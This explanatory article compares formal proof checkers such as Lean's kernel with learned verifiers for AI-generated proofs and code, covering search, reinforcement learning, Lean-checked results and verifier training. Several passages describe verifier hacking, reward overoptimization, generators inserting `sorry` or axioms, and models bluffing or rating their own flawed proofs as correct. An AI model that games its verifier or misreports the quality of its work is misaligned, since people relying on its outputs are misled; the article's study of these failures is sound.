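# Formal proof checkers versus learned verifiers in AI theorem proving and code generation

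## Search, checking and the three kinds of verifier

Proof checkers and learned verifiers are programs that AI systems use to separate good outputs from bad ones. Systems that prove theorems or write software commonly use a generator, usually a large language model, to propose many candidate proofs, answers or programs for the same problem. A verifier accepts, rejects or scores each candidate, and the system keeps those that pass. This can work even if the generator is wrong nearly every time, as long as it is sometimes right and the verifier can identify the correct candidates.

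A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms by the rules of a fixed logic. A learned verifier is a model trained or prompted to estimate whether a candidate proof or program is correct. Programmers mostly rely on a third kind of verifier, the test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The choice of verifier determines how much of a strong generator's output is accepted and how far people can rely on it.

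A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong candidate, and *complete* if it never rejects a correct one. Its *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong candidates it accepts, so a sound verifier has a rate of zero.

A program meant to return the largest number in a list might start from 0 and replace that value whenever it finds a larger number. It correctly returns 3 for the list 3, 1, 2, but it returns 0 for the list −3, −1, where the right answer is −1. A test suite containing only positive numbers accepts this program, so the suite is unsound. If it passes two of every ten wrong programs, its false acceptance rate is 20%. The suite is still complete if its expected outputs are right, because every correct program then passes.

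One small theorem states that if a is true and b is true, then "a and b and a" is true. A proof checker rejects a formal proof of it that supplies the evidence for b where the evidence for a belongs. It also rejects the sentence "all three parts are among the assumptions", which would satisfy a human reader but is not in the checker's language. The checker is sound but far from complete when measured against everything that mathematicians count as a proof.

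Correctness here is relative to a *specification*, the formal statement of what a theorem says or what a program must do. The manual for Lean, a widely used proof assistant, warns users to distinguish a proof's validity from the meaning of the statement it proves. The distinction matters most when an AI system has also written the statement by translating ordinary mathematics into a formal language (*autoformalization*), because a sound checker will accept a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem.

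### What each check looks at

In Lean, the small theorem and its two-line proof look like this:

```lean
theorem demo (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro ha
  exact And.intro hb ha
```

The top line is the statement. It introduces two propositions, names the assumptions that they hold (`ha` and `hb`), and gives the conclusion after the last colon. The two lines below it are tactics, which Lean's *Tactics*, a tutorial chapter, describes as instructions for building a proof. What they build is a proof term, and for a theorem of this form Lean prints a very short one:

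```lean
fun a b ha hb => ⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩
```

This term is a function that takes two propositions with evidence for each, and returns the evidence for a paired with a second pair, which holds the evidence for b and for a. The theorem's statement is the function's type, and checking the proof means checking that the term has that type. According to Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a parser turns the text into a syntax tree, an elaborator runs the tactics and translates everything into a much simpler core language, and the *kernel* checks the result. The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that has to be trusted. Lean's manual points out that a faulty tactic cannot by itself establish a false theorem, because every tactic's output has to pass through the kernel. The same is true of a language model that writes tactics more or less at random. Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly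 called Coq, divides the work the same way. Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes its kernel as a type checker that receives a proof term from the tactics.

A test suite is exact on the inputs it tries and gives no information about the rest. How much that matters depends on which model writes the programs. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined programs that 17 language models wrote for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming tasks, using the benchmark's original tests as the verifier and an extended set of tests as the ground truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. A false acceptance rate therefore has to be measured for each pairing of verifier and generator.

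Learned verifiers come in several forms. An *outcome reward model* scores a complete answer. A *process reward model* scores each step, so it can locate where an argument goes wrong. A *generative verifier* writes a critique in ordinary language before giving its verdict. All of them learn from examples of good and bad work, and they can judge things that have no formal specification, such as a proof written in English. However, they both reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On average, a judge accepted about 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. Adding a second judge helped less than one might hope, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. The answers came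 from Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, so the exact rates are dated. The overlap between judges' errors is more worrying, because it limits the benefit of adding more judges.

### How search presses on a verifier

Verification is easy when the verifier checks only one attempt per problem and that attempt wasn't optimized for its score. Search makes verification harder because it selects whatever the verifier rates highly, including wrong outputs rated highly by mistake. *Verifier hacking* occurs when search or training raises the verifier's score without raising correctness.

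*Best-of-n* applies the least pressure. The generator draws n candidates, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The generator itself doesn't change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far this selection shifts the output distribution, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 at n = 10, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and only 10 at n = 60,000.

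Tree search uses the verifier before a proof is finished. At each point, the generator proposes several next steps, the verifier scores the positions they lead to, and the search extends the promising ones and drops the others. A finished proof may depend on hundreds of these scores, and an error in any of them can misdirect the search. A proof checker can confirm that a step is legal but not whether the remaining goals can feasibly be proved, so the scores for unfinished proofs usually come from a learned model.

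Reinforcement learning goes further than search because it uses the verifier's verdict as a reward and changes the generator's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. If the verifier accepts even one wrong answer, later samples become more likely to use the same trick on any problem where it works. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the trained model and the original grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when nothing limited it.

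Their experiment used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, optimizing against a smaller model first raised the large model's score and later lowered it. They also warned against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same gain, but when they plotted the large model's score against the smaller model's, the methods looked much alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. The ordering from weak to strong pressure therefore describes how deeply the verdict affects generation, not how much damage each method does.

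How much optimization a learned verifier can withstand depends partly on its training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit for reward models that learn from pairwise comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the real improvement grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Doubling the useful KL budget therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. A sound verifier has no such limit, because it accepts no wrong candidate, however extensive the search.

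### Coverage and selected accuracy

Two measurements together show how well a verifier selects from the candidates a search produces. *Coverage*, also called pass@n, is the share of problems for which at least one of n candidates is correct. *Selected accuracy* is the share for which the verifier picks a correct candidate. The gap between them is the share of problems for which the generator produced a correct candidate but the verifier did not pick one.

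That gap can be very large. Iyengar tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark with up to 10,000 samples each. Coverage reached 98%, while choosing the most common answer, a crude verifier that tests only for agreement, stayed near 43%. The 98% may be inflated, since the benchmark grades only the final answer and 10,000 tries allow many lucky guesses, but guesses are unlikely to explain most of the 55-point gap. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) explain why voting accuracy levels off. A vote converges on the model's most frequent answer, so when that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to select it.

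*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the shortfall of selection against coverage the "generation-verification gap". This is easily confused with the *generator–verifier gap*, which in most discussions of self-improvement means the amount by which a system judges solutions better than it produces them. A system may judge solutions considerably better than it produces them and still pick badly from 10,000 candidates. The paper's system, Weaver, pools the scores of many imperfect verifiers, and its results in Iyengar's comparison were mixed. Submitting Weaver's top-scored candidate gave 86–93% on MATH-500, against about 81% for selection by individual judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it gave about 43%, less than a single call to one judge.

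Unsoundness and incompleteness reduce selected accuracy in different ways. Suppose each candidate for a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others. Coverage with n candidates is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and a sound verifier that recognises only a fraction τ of the correct candidates succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − τp)ⁿ. With p = 0.2 and n = 20, coverage is 99%, but a sound verifier that misses half of the correct candidates succeeds only 88% of the time. Drawing 40 candidates brings this back to nearly 99%, so a strong generator can make up for incompleteness of this kind with more samples. False acceptances limit selected accuracy however many samples are drawn, and they do the most harm on hard problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that accepted answers were wrong more often where the generator had needed more attempts to get one accepted.

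However, the calculation assumes that the verifier rejects correct candidates at random. If it rejects every correct candidate for some problem, τ is zero for that problem and further sampling is useless. This can happen with a proof checker when the generator can find the right answer but not a formal proof of it.

### An agent that acts only on proof

An older piece of theory takes that situation to its limit. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), described what they call a suggester–verifier agent. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and wanted to know how an AI system could safely rewrite itself. Their agent has a fallback policy, which supplies a default action for every observation. It also has a suggester, an intelligent component that nobody fully trusts.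 After an observation o, the suggester may propose an action a, but it must attach a formal proof of the statement

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)),

where EU stands for expected utility. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes action a; otherwise it takes the default. The agent never has to calculate the utilities, since a formal definition is enough for the proof to refer to. If the logic proves only true things and the definition fits the world, the agent does at least as well as its fallback, however foolish or hostile the suggester may be. The fallback could simply be "do nothing".

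The guarantee requires rejecting any action that comes without a proof, however good the action is and even if the suggester has been right about such actions a thousand times in a row. Soares (2014) notes in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* that only some safe policies are provably safe. Suppose the proposed action replaces the agent with a successor of the same design that relies on the same logic. To show that the successor will act well, the agent wants to argue that whatever the successor proves is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove even its own consistency, so the argument fails even when the rewrite is obviously harmless. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. One workaround gives each successor a slightly weaker logic than its parent's, but an agent that starts seven levels up can then rewrite itself only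 seven times. Adding an axiom that whatever the successor proves is true is worse. An agent whose goal is that somebody eventually presses a button can then reason that its next version will make sure this happens, and every later version can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

Opinions differ on how far to insist on proofs, which might waste a powerful proposer, rather than settle for high confidence. MIRI's *New report* (2015) said real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended proofs as the best formal model then available. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that progress in verification and language models is a reason to reconsider self-modifying systems in which every modification carries a proof.

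*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the proof requirement in Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It replaces the proof with a statistical test on fresh data and limits the risk taken on each test, so that the chance of ever adopting a change that is no improvement stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. In one experiment, the system tuned a numerical integration routine over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. With only a quick screening, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that was no improvement. With the statistical test, none did. The test solved slightly more tasks by the end than the quick screening, 77.7% compared with 75.8%, but required about nine times as many evaluations. A policy of rejecting every change also avoided bad changes, but solved 47% of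 tasks.

The relaxed check also rejected good proposals. Because it spreads a limited risk of error over an endless series of attempts, it tests each one more strictly than the last. By the tenth attempt in a simulation, the chance of recognising a modest but real improvement had fallen from 29% to under 5%. An ordinary 5% test for each change did as well on the integration task with fewer resources, but it gives no guarantee over the whole series. Unlike a proof, the statistical guarantee also depends on how the candidates and data were produced. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that when agents keep enlarging the set of changes they can consider, a gain on validation data is not enough unless that set stays bounded relative to the amount of data. Otherwise, a proposer with enough candidates will find one that passes by luck.

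## The case for accepting only machine-checked proofs

A formal proof cannot pass by luck in this way. Its validity depends only on the statement, the proof and the rules of the logic, not on how many candidates failed before it or what produced them. Supporters of machine-checked proof therefore propose using any generator, however opaque or unreliable, and accepting only what the proof checker passes. If the checker is sound, a bad generator wastes computing time but cannot get a false theorem accepted. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) credits Lean's checking with allowing researchers to trust AI-generated proofs. Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization applies this policy strictly. A solution must be correct and pass an automatic comparison with the given statement, and it gets no extra credit for being readable or reusable.

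The policy depends heavily on the kernel, so it matters how the kernel works and how outsiders can check its results.

### How the kernel checks a proof term

Whether a language model writes tactics or a proof term directly, the kernel receives a term. For the theorem "a and b and a", the term is `⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩`, and the kernel works out its type from the inside out. Since `hb` has type b and `ha` has type a, the inner pair has type b ∧ a. Putting `ha` in front gives a ∧ (b ∧ a), which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the term. With `hb` in front, the type would be b ∧ (b ∧ a), which does not match.

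Long proofs work in the same way. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns evidence for A into evidence for B, so using an earlier theorem means applying its function to evidence of the right type. The kernel sometimes also has to compute, for instance to establish that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number. It never needs to judge whether the argument is natural or its author understood it.

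A term may also depend on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. A generator could therefore declare the desired theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, or fill a gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean can reveal either by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that `sorry` adds. Ordinary mathematics needs only three axioms, which make equivalent propositions equal, allow an element to be chosen from any non-empty type, and make related elements equal when a construction groups them together.

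### LCF and the de Bruijn criterion

A modern proof assistant is a large program, and two old designs keep most of it out of the trusted part, called the kernel. Robin Milner's group built one of these designs into Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant of the 1970s. In LCF, theorems are values of a special data type, and the programming language lets only the kernel create values of that type. The kernel provides a few functions, one for each rule of the logic. For example, one function takes the theorems "if p, then q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q". Any other code, including code from an AI, can call these functions in any order. A mistaken call returns either an error or a true theorem that doesn't help with the proof. HOL Light and Isabelle follow this design, and HOL Light's kernel has ten basic rules of inference.

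An LCF system doesn't need to store the proof, because only the rules can produce a theorem value. This saves memory, but anyone who later doubts the theorem has to rerun the whole program, which may be code that an AI wrote.

The de Bruijn criterion requires a proof assistant to produce proof objects that a small, independent program can recheck. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who started the Automath proof-checking project in the late 1960s. Lean and Rocq meet the criterion by keeping proof terms. A sceptic can export these terms to a file and check them with someone else's program, perhaps written in a different programming language, without running the original tactics. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends using several such checkers, since a bug in one will hopefully not be in the others. This advice became more important in 2026, when AI models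 found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. A public collection of Lean checkers now has 36 entries.

The two designs can be combined. Breitner, who develops Lean, spent part of the summer of 2026 on a checker that justified each of its steps inside a small LCF-style system for set theory. It checked a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Breitner abandoned it before writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own soundness.

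### Why extra candidates cannot hurt

When the statement to be proved is fixed in advance, a sound checker closes the gap between coverage and selected accuracy. If a generator writes n formal proofs, the system can return any proof that passes, so it succeeds exactly when at least one is valid, which is also what coverage measures. A proof checker would therefore close the 55-point gap that Iyengar found for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but both figures would then count only the problems for which the model could write a formal proof, probably far fewer than before.

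Accepting only machine-checked proofs makes even a very unreliable generator useful. If the generator proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 5,000. A learned verifier that accepted every right candidate and only 1% of wrong ones would accept, on average, one right candidate and ten wrong ones from 1,000 attempts. From 5,000 it would accept five right and fifty wrong, so extra sampling would not make an accepted candidate more trustworthy. A proof-checked system can also report that it has no proof when nothing passes, whereas best-of-n with a learned verifier would return its highest-scoring guess.

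In practice, a proof checker may reject a valid proof, for example because it runs out of time or memory. Such rejections lower both coverage and selected accuracy, but raising the time or memory limit can often reverse them.

### Lean's verdict as a training reward

The checker's verdicts can also train the generator. With a sound checker, a model cannot raise its reward by learning to write convincing but invalid proofs. AlphaProof, which helped Google DeepMind reach silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned from Lean's verdicts. But the claim that extra candidates can only help holds for a fixed generator, and training can make a generator worse at long searches even when every reward is correct.

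He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found this in *Rewarding the Unlikely* using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The model writes 32 proofs of each theorem, and Lean gives each proof a reward of 1 if it is valid and 0 if not. GRPO turns each reward into a score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of the 32 proofs are valid, those two score about +3.9 and the other thirty about −0.26. Training then makes proofs with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all 32 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem.

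He et al. trained an open DeepSeek prover on 9,600 theorems and held back 200 for testing. With up to 16 attempts per theorem, the trained model did much better than the original. Its lead shrank as the number of attempts increased, and near the maximum of 512 it did worse than the original.

To see why, suppose that training raises a model's chance of proving each theorem by a fifth. If the model already proves a theorem half the time, it was already almost certain to succeed within 512 attempts. If it proves a theorem once in 512 attempts, its chance of succeeding within 512 rises from 63% to 70%. Gains at large n therefore have to come from proofs the model rarely produces, but GRPO almost never made the rarest valid proofs more likely. He et al. call this *rank bias*.

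Their remedy, the *unlikeliness reward*, ranks the proofs in each group by how probable they were under the current model and pays less for the common ones:

r = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G)

Here R is Lean's verdict, G is the size of the group, and the rank counts up from 0 for the most probable proof. In a group of 32, the most probable proof receives a reward of 0.75 if it is valid, the least probable receives about 0.99 if it is valid, and any invalid proof receives 0. When nearly every proof in a group is valid, the reward for the most common one can fall below the group's average, and training then makes that proof less likely. A second change was to take two optimization steps per batch instead of one. GRPO limits how much an update can raise the probability of any single proof, so once the common proofs have reached that limit, the second step mostly affects the rare ones.

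During a single pass through the 9,600 training theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the original model proved 7,707 and ordinary GRPO proved 7,860. The version with both changes, which also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, proved 8,065. On the held-out theorems, the new reward substantially raised the success rate when many attempts were allowed, but slightly lowered it when only one or two were.

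He and colleagues then trained the modified version on 11,000 harder theorems and compared it with DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learned model:

| Theorems proved within 128 attempts | Original model | DeepSeek's trained model | He and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out theorems | 83.1% | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| miniF2F (competition problems) | 49.2% | 51.2% | 50.6% |

The two trained models differ by about as much as results vary between trials, and both are weak provers by current standards. The diagnosis of rank bias is more useful than the score. A sound verifier prevents false proofs from being rewarded, but the training method determines whether the generator's proofs stay varied enough for a long search.

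Lean also returns error messages, which a model can use to repair a failed proof. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small provers to write a proof, read Lean's error message and try again within the same attempt. One of them proved 70.4% of miniF2F with 128 attempts, about the same share as it had proved with 1,024 attempts before this training. The main reward was still Lean's pass-or-fail result, and a more detailed reward based on the error messages did not help. Ji and colleagues had to limit training to theorems that the model proved in between one-eighth and one-half of its attempts, because a model learns little from a pass-or-fail reward on theorems that are far too hard or already easy.

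### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence for the policy is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, compared with the 13 million Anthropic had generated for Fermat's Last Theorem, and no paper accompanied it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had guided the approach but had not yet mastered much of the mathematics Claude used to finish the proof.

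The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post published on a mathematicians' blog about Lean eight days before Alpöge's release. The criteria are that the formal statement matches the informal one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

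Only the first criterion required mathematical judgement. A wrong formal statement would have made all the other checks worthless, but this one was short and was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

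Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the results of the machine checks on the day of the release. All 175,187 files compiled. The main theorem and its four companions, which include the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof took up 61.6 gigabytes. An independent checker called nanoda, written in Rust, accepted it in 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. Another checker, lean4lean, hit its default step limit on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit.

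The export also dealt with a security problem. Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, so 17 million lines from an AI might in principle have tampered with the software meant to check them. The exported file contains only data, and the checkers read it without running any of the original code.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, as did Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude Code comes from the company whose model had found the proof, which in ordinary peer review would look like a conflict of interest. It mattered little here because both mathematicians published what others needed to repeat the work, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got the same exported proof.

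On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that the theorem statements had not changed and checked the new proof with six kernels, which all accepted it. Because the kernels checked the new proof from scratch, nobody had to compare it with the original, find out what Claude had cut, or trust the rewriting any more than the original search.

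Understanding the proof is taking longer. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available but expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Torres also reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human for human readers. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Readers could criticise the draft far more easily than 17 million lines of Lean, but they had no comparable way to settle whether it was right.

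An explanation of a smaller proof can follow within weeks. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle together solved a problem of Paul Erdős about which products of factorials divide others, and their final output was a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translated it into ordinary mathematics, and modified versions of the argument later solved two more Erdős problems.

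### OpenAI's ten results

Lean can also be used after the search has finished. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results by an internal version of its model Astra on ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. Astra constructed a non-sofic group, which shows that not every group can be approximated by finite permutations in a certain sense, a question open since 1999. It also disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture about operator algebras and found new upper bounds on how densely spheres can pack. The text Astra generated while finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices for a current model.

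People at OpenAI used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each one in Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the release included 249 pages of manuscripts and Lean proofs of all ten results, none containing `sorry`. The same kernel could check all ten proofs, while conventional refereeing would have needed several groups of specialists because the problems range from coding theory to quantum complexity.

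A Lean proof does not show who deserves credit for the ideas. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that researchers in the field said key ideas behind the ten results may have come from their own unpublished work.

About 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's larger October release came with Lean code, though some of that code proved less than the paper's main theorem. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and Xena points out that none of the three had Lean code. Three papers are too few to estimate an error rate, but a complete formal proof of their main theorems would have exposed the mistake before release.

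## The case for accepting what a learned verifier approves

More than half of the papers in OpenAI's October release came without Lean code, so a reader has only the written argument to evaluate. Most other reasoning, in mathematics and elsewhere, hasn't been formalized either. A learned verifier can assess such arguments. If the alternative is to discard everything that lacks a formal proof, even an imperfect verifier may save a great deal of good work.

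Some open problems can be solved by finding an object that a short program can check, such as an arrangement of points with a certain property. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the vast majority instead require a proof of a general statement. Lean can check such a proof only if someone can state the theorem using the definitions in Mathlib, perhaps with a few short additions. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues estimate in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) that formalizing research mathematics takes months or years of expert effort, even with a lot of help from AI. The Lean proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released in 2026 suggest this estimate is out of date for companies with the strongest models, though perhaps not for everyone else.

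Checking only the final answer can't replace reading the proof. In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets that turn proof problems into questions with short, checkable answers. They gave the questions to an undergraduate with modest competition experience. On a set built from inequalities, the student tried special values and got 84% right with a one-minute limit. On a set of true-or-false questions about theorems, the student got 70% right with a five-minute limit. A model that trains on such questions can learn the same shortcuts.

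A learned verifier can also identify where an argument fails. Barkallah and colleagues give an example from an AI-written solution to an olympiad problem. One lemma showed that a certain set could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly inferred from this that all nonzero elements of the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second, and the verifier flagged this step. A generator can use this kind of feedback to repair the proof.

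Learned verifiers improve when the underlying models do. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared weak and strong models on three collections of proofs. The models all accepted roughly the same share of the correct proofs, but the stronger models caught far more of the flawed ones. Newer judges may therefore have a lower false acceptance rate than the 51% that Iyengar measured for older ones.

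### Where the training labels come from

The simplest way to train a verifier is to show it complete solutions and tell it which ones reached the right answer. This doesn't show the verifier which step of a wrong solution contains the mistake, and it rewards solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label the steps instead. The labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 competition problems, and could label ambiguous steps neutral.

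A verifier learns little from labels on obvious errors, so the team prioritised labelling solutions that reached a wrong answer but that its current process reward model rated highly. It retrained the model several times as labels came in. The final model scored a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. Those 500 problems later became MATH-500, the benchmark Iyengar used to test judges.

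Human labels of this kind are expensive, and later methods replaced most of them with sampling. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several of these methods. In Math-Shepherd, a model continues a partial solution many times, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the label for the latest step. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. OmegaPRM uses tree search to produce such labels in larger numbers. These labels require only computing time, but they measure whether the generator can still reach the answer, not whether the step is valid. A generator may recover from a false step, or fail after a correct one because the remaining steps are hard. Both methods also need a known final answer, which proof problems usually lack.

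Learned verifiers for proofs tend to write a critique before giving a score. This makes them harder to train, because the critique can be wrong even when the score is right.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to criticise proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes and criticises proofs in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) began with the verifier. They collected 17,503 proof problems from olympiads and similar contests, generated proofs with an earlier DeepSeek model, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete, rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed proof.

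The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and predicts a score s′. If the experts' score is s, its reward is

1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the output follows a fixed format. A verifier that gives a perfect score to a proof worth 0.5 thus receives 0.5. The team trained it with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in which He and colleagues found rank bias.

The verifier can earn this reward in full by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it lists faults that are not there. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a *meta-verifier*, a second model that reads the verifier's critique and judges whether the faults are real and justify the score. They trained it on critiques that mathematicians had graded. They then multiplied the verifier's score reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that an invented fault lowered the reward even when the score was right. The average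 quality of the critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the reward, the rise may overstate the improvement that a human reader would see.

The generator needed a similar correction. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found faults. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

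R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score).

The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is high if the generator's own score matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves of the generator's critique. A worthless proof that the generator rates as perfect receives no reward, but the same proof receives 0.24 if the generator describes its faults accurately. A correct proof receives at least 0.76, and the full reward of 1 if the generator also rates it as correct. The generator therefore receives more reward for reporting faults it cannot fix than for ignoring them, and much more for fixing them.

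As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them, so the team eventually automated the labelling. The verifier writes n critiques of each new proof, and the meta-verifier runs m checks on each critique that reports a fault. A critique counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it. If at least k valid critiques give the proof its lowest score, that score becomes its label. If no critique contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1, a perfect score. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, if the verifier misses the same fault in all n critiques, the flawed proof is labelled 1 and used to train the next verifier.

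For the hardest contest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores, pairs each with eight reviews, preferably ones that report faults, and writes a revised proof for every pair. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 reviews or it has completed 16 rounds. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model reached gold-medal level on both the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved five of the six problems, and the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four of the six and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90.

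The agreement between the model's verdicts and the experts' matters more here than the medals. For each problem the model fully solved, its proof passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified real faults in its own proofs. But these were 24 contest problems, each with a known, fairly short solution.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies the same idea to research. It uses a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all running on the model Gemini Deep Think, and repeats the cycle until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. Feng, Trinh and colleagues found in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) that the model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing when it examined the final text separately from the reasoning that produced it. They suggest that the long reasoning may make a wrong conclusion seem supported,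 or that training may reward bluffing.

Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems, and human graders gave those solutions a score of 98.3%. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were right. Aletheia also produced all the mathematics in a paper on eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry, though a human wrote the published version.

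Open problems were a much harsher test. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that a public database of Paul Erdős's questions then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the outcome at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Responses that the verifier marked as potentially correct | 212 |
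| Responses that people could definitely grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem that Erdős meant | 13 |

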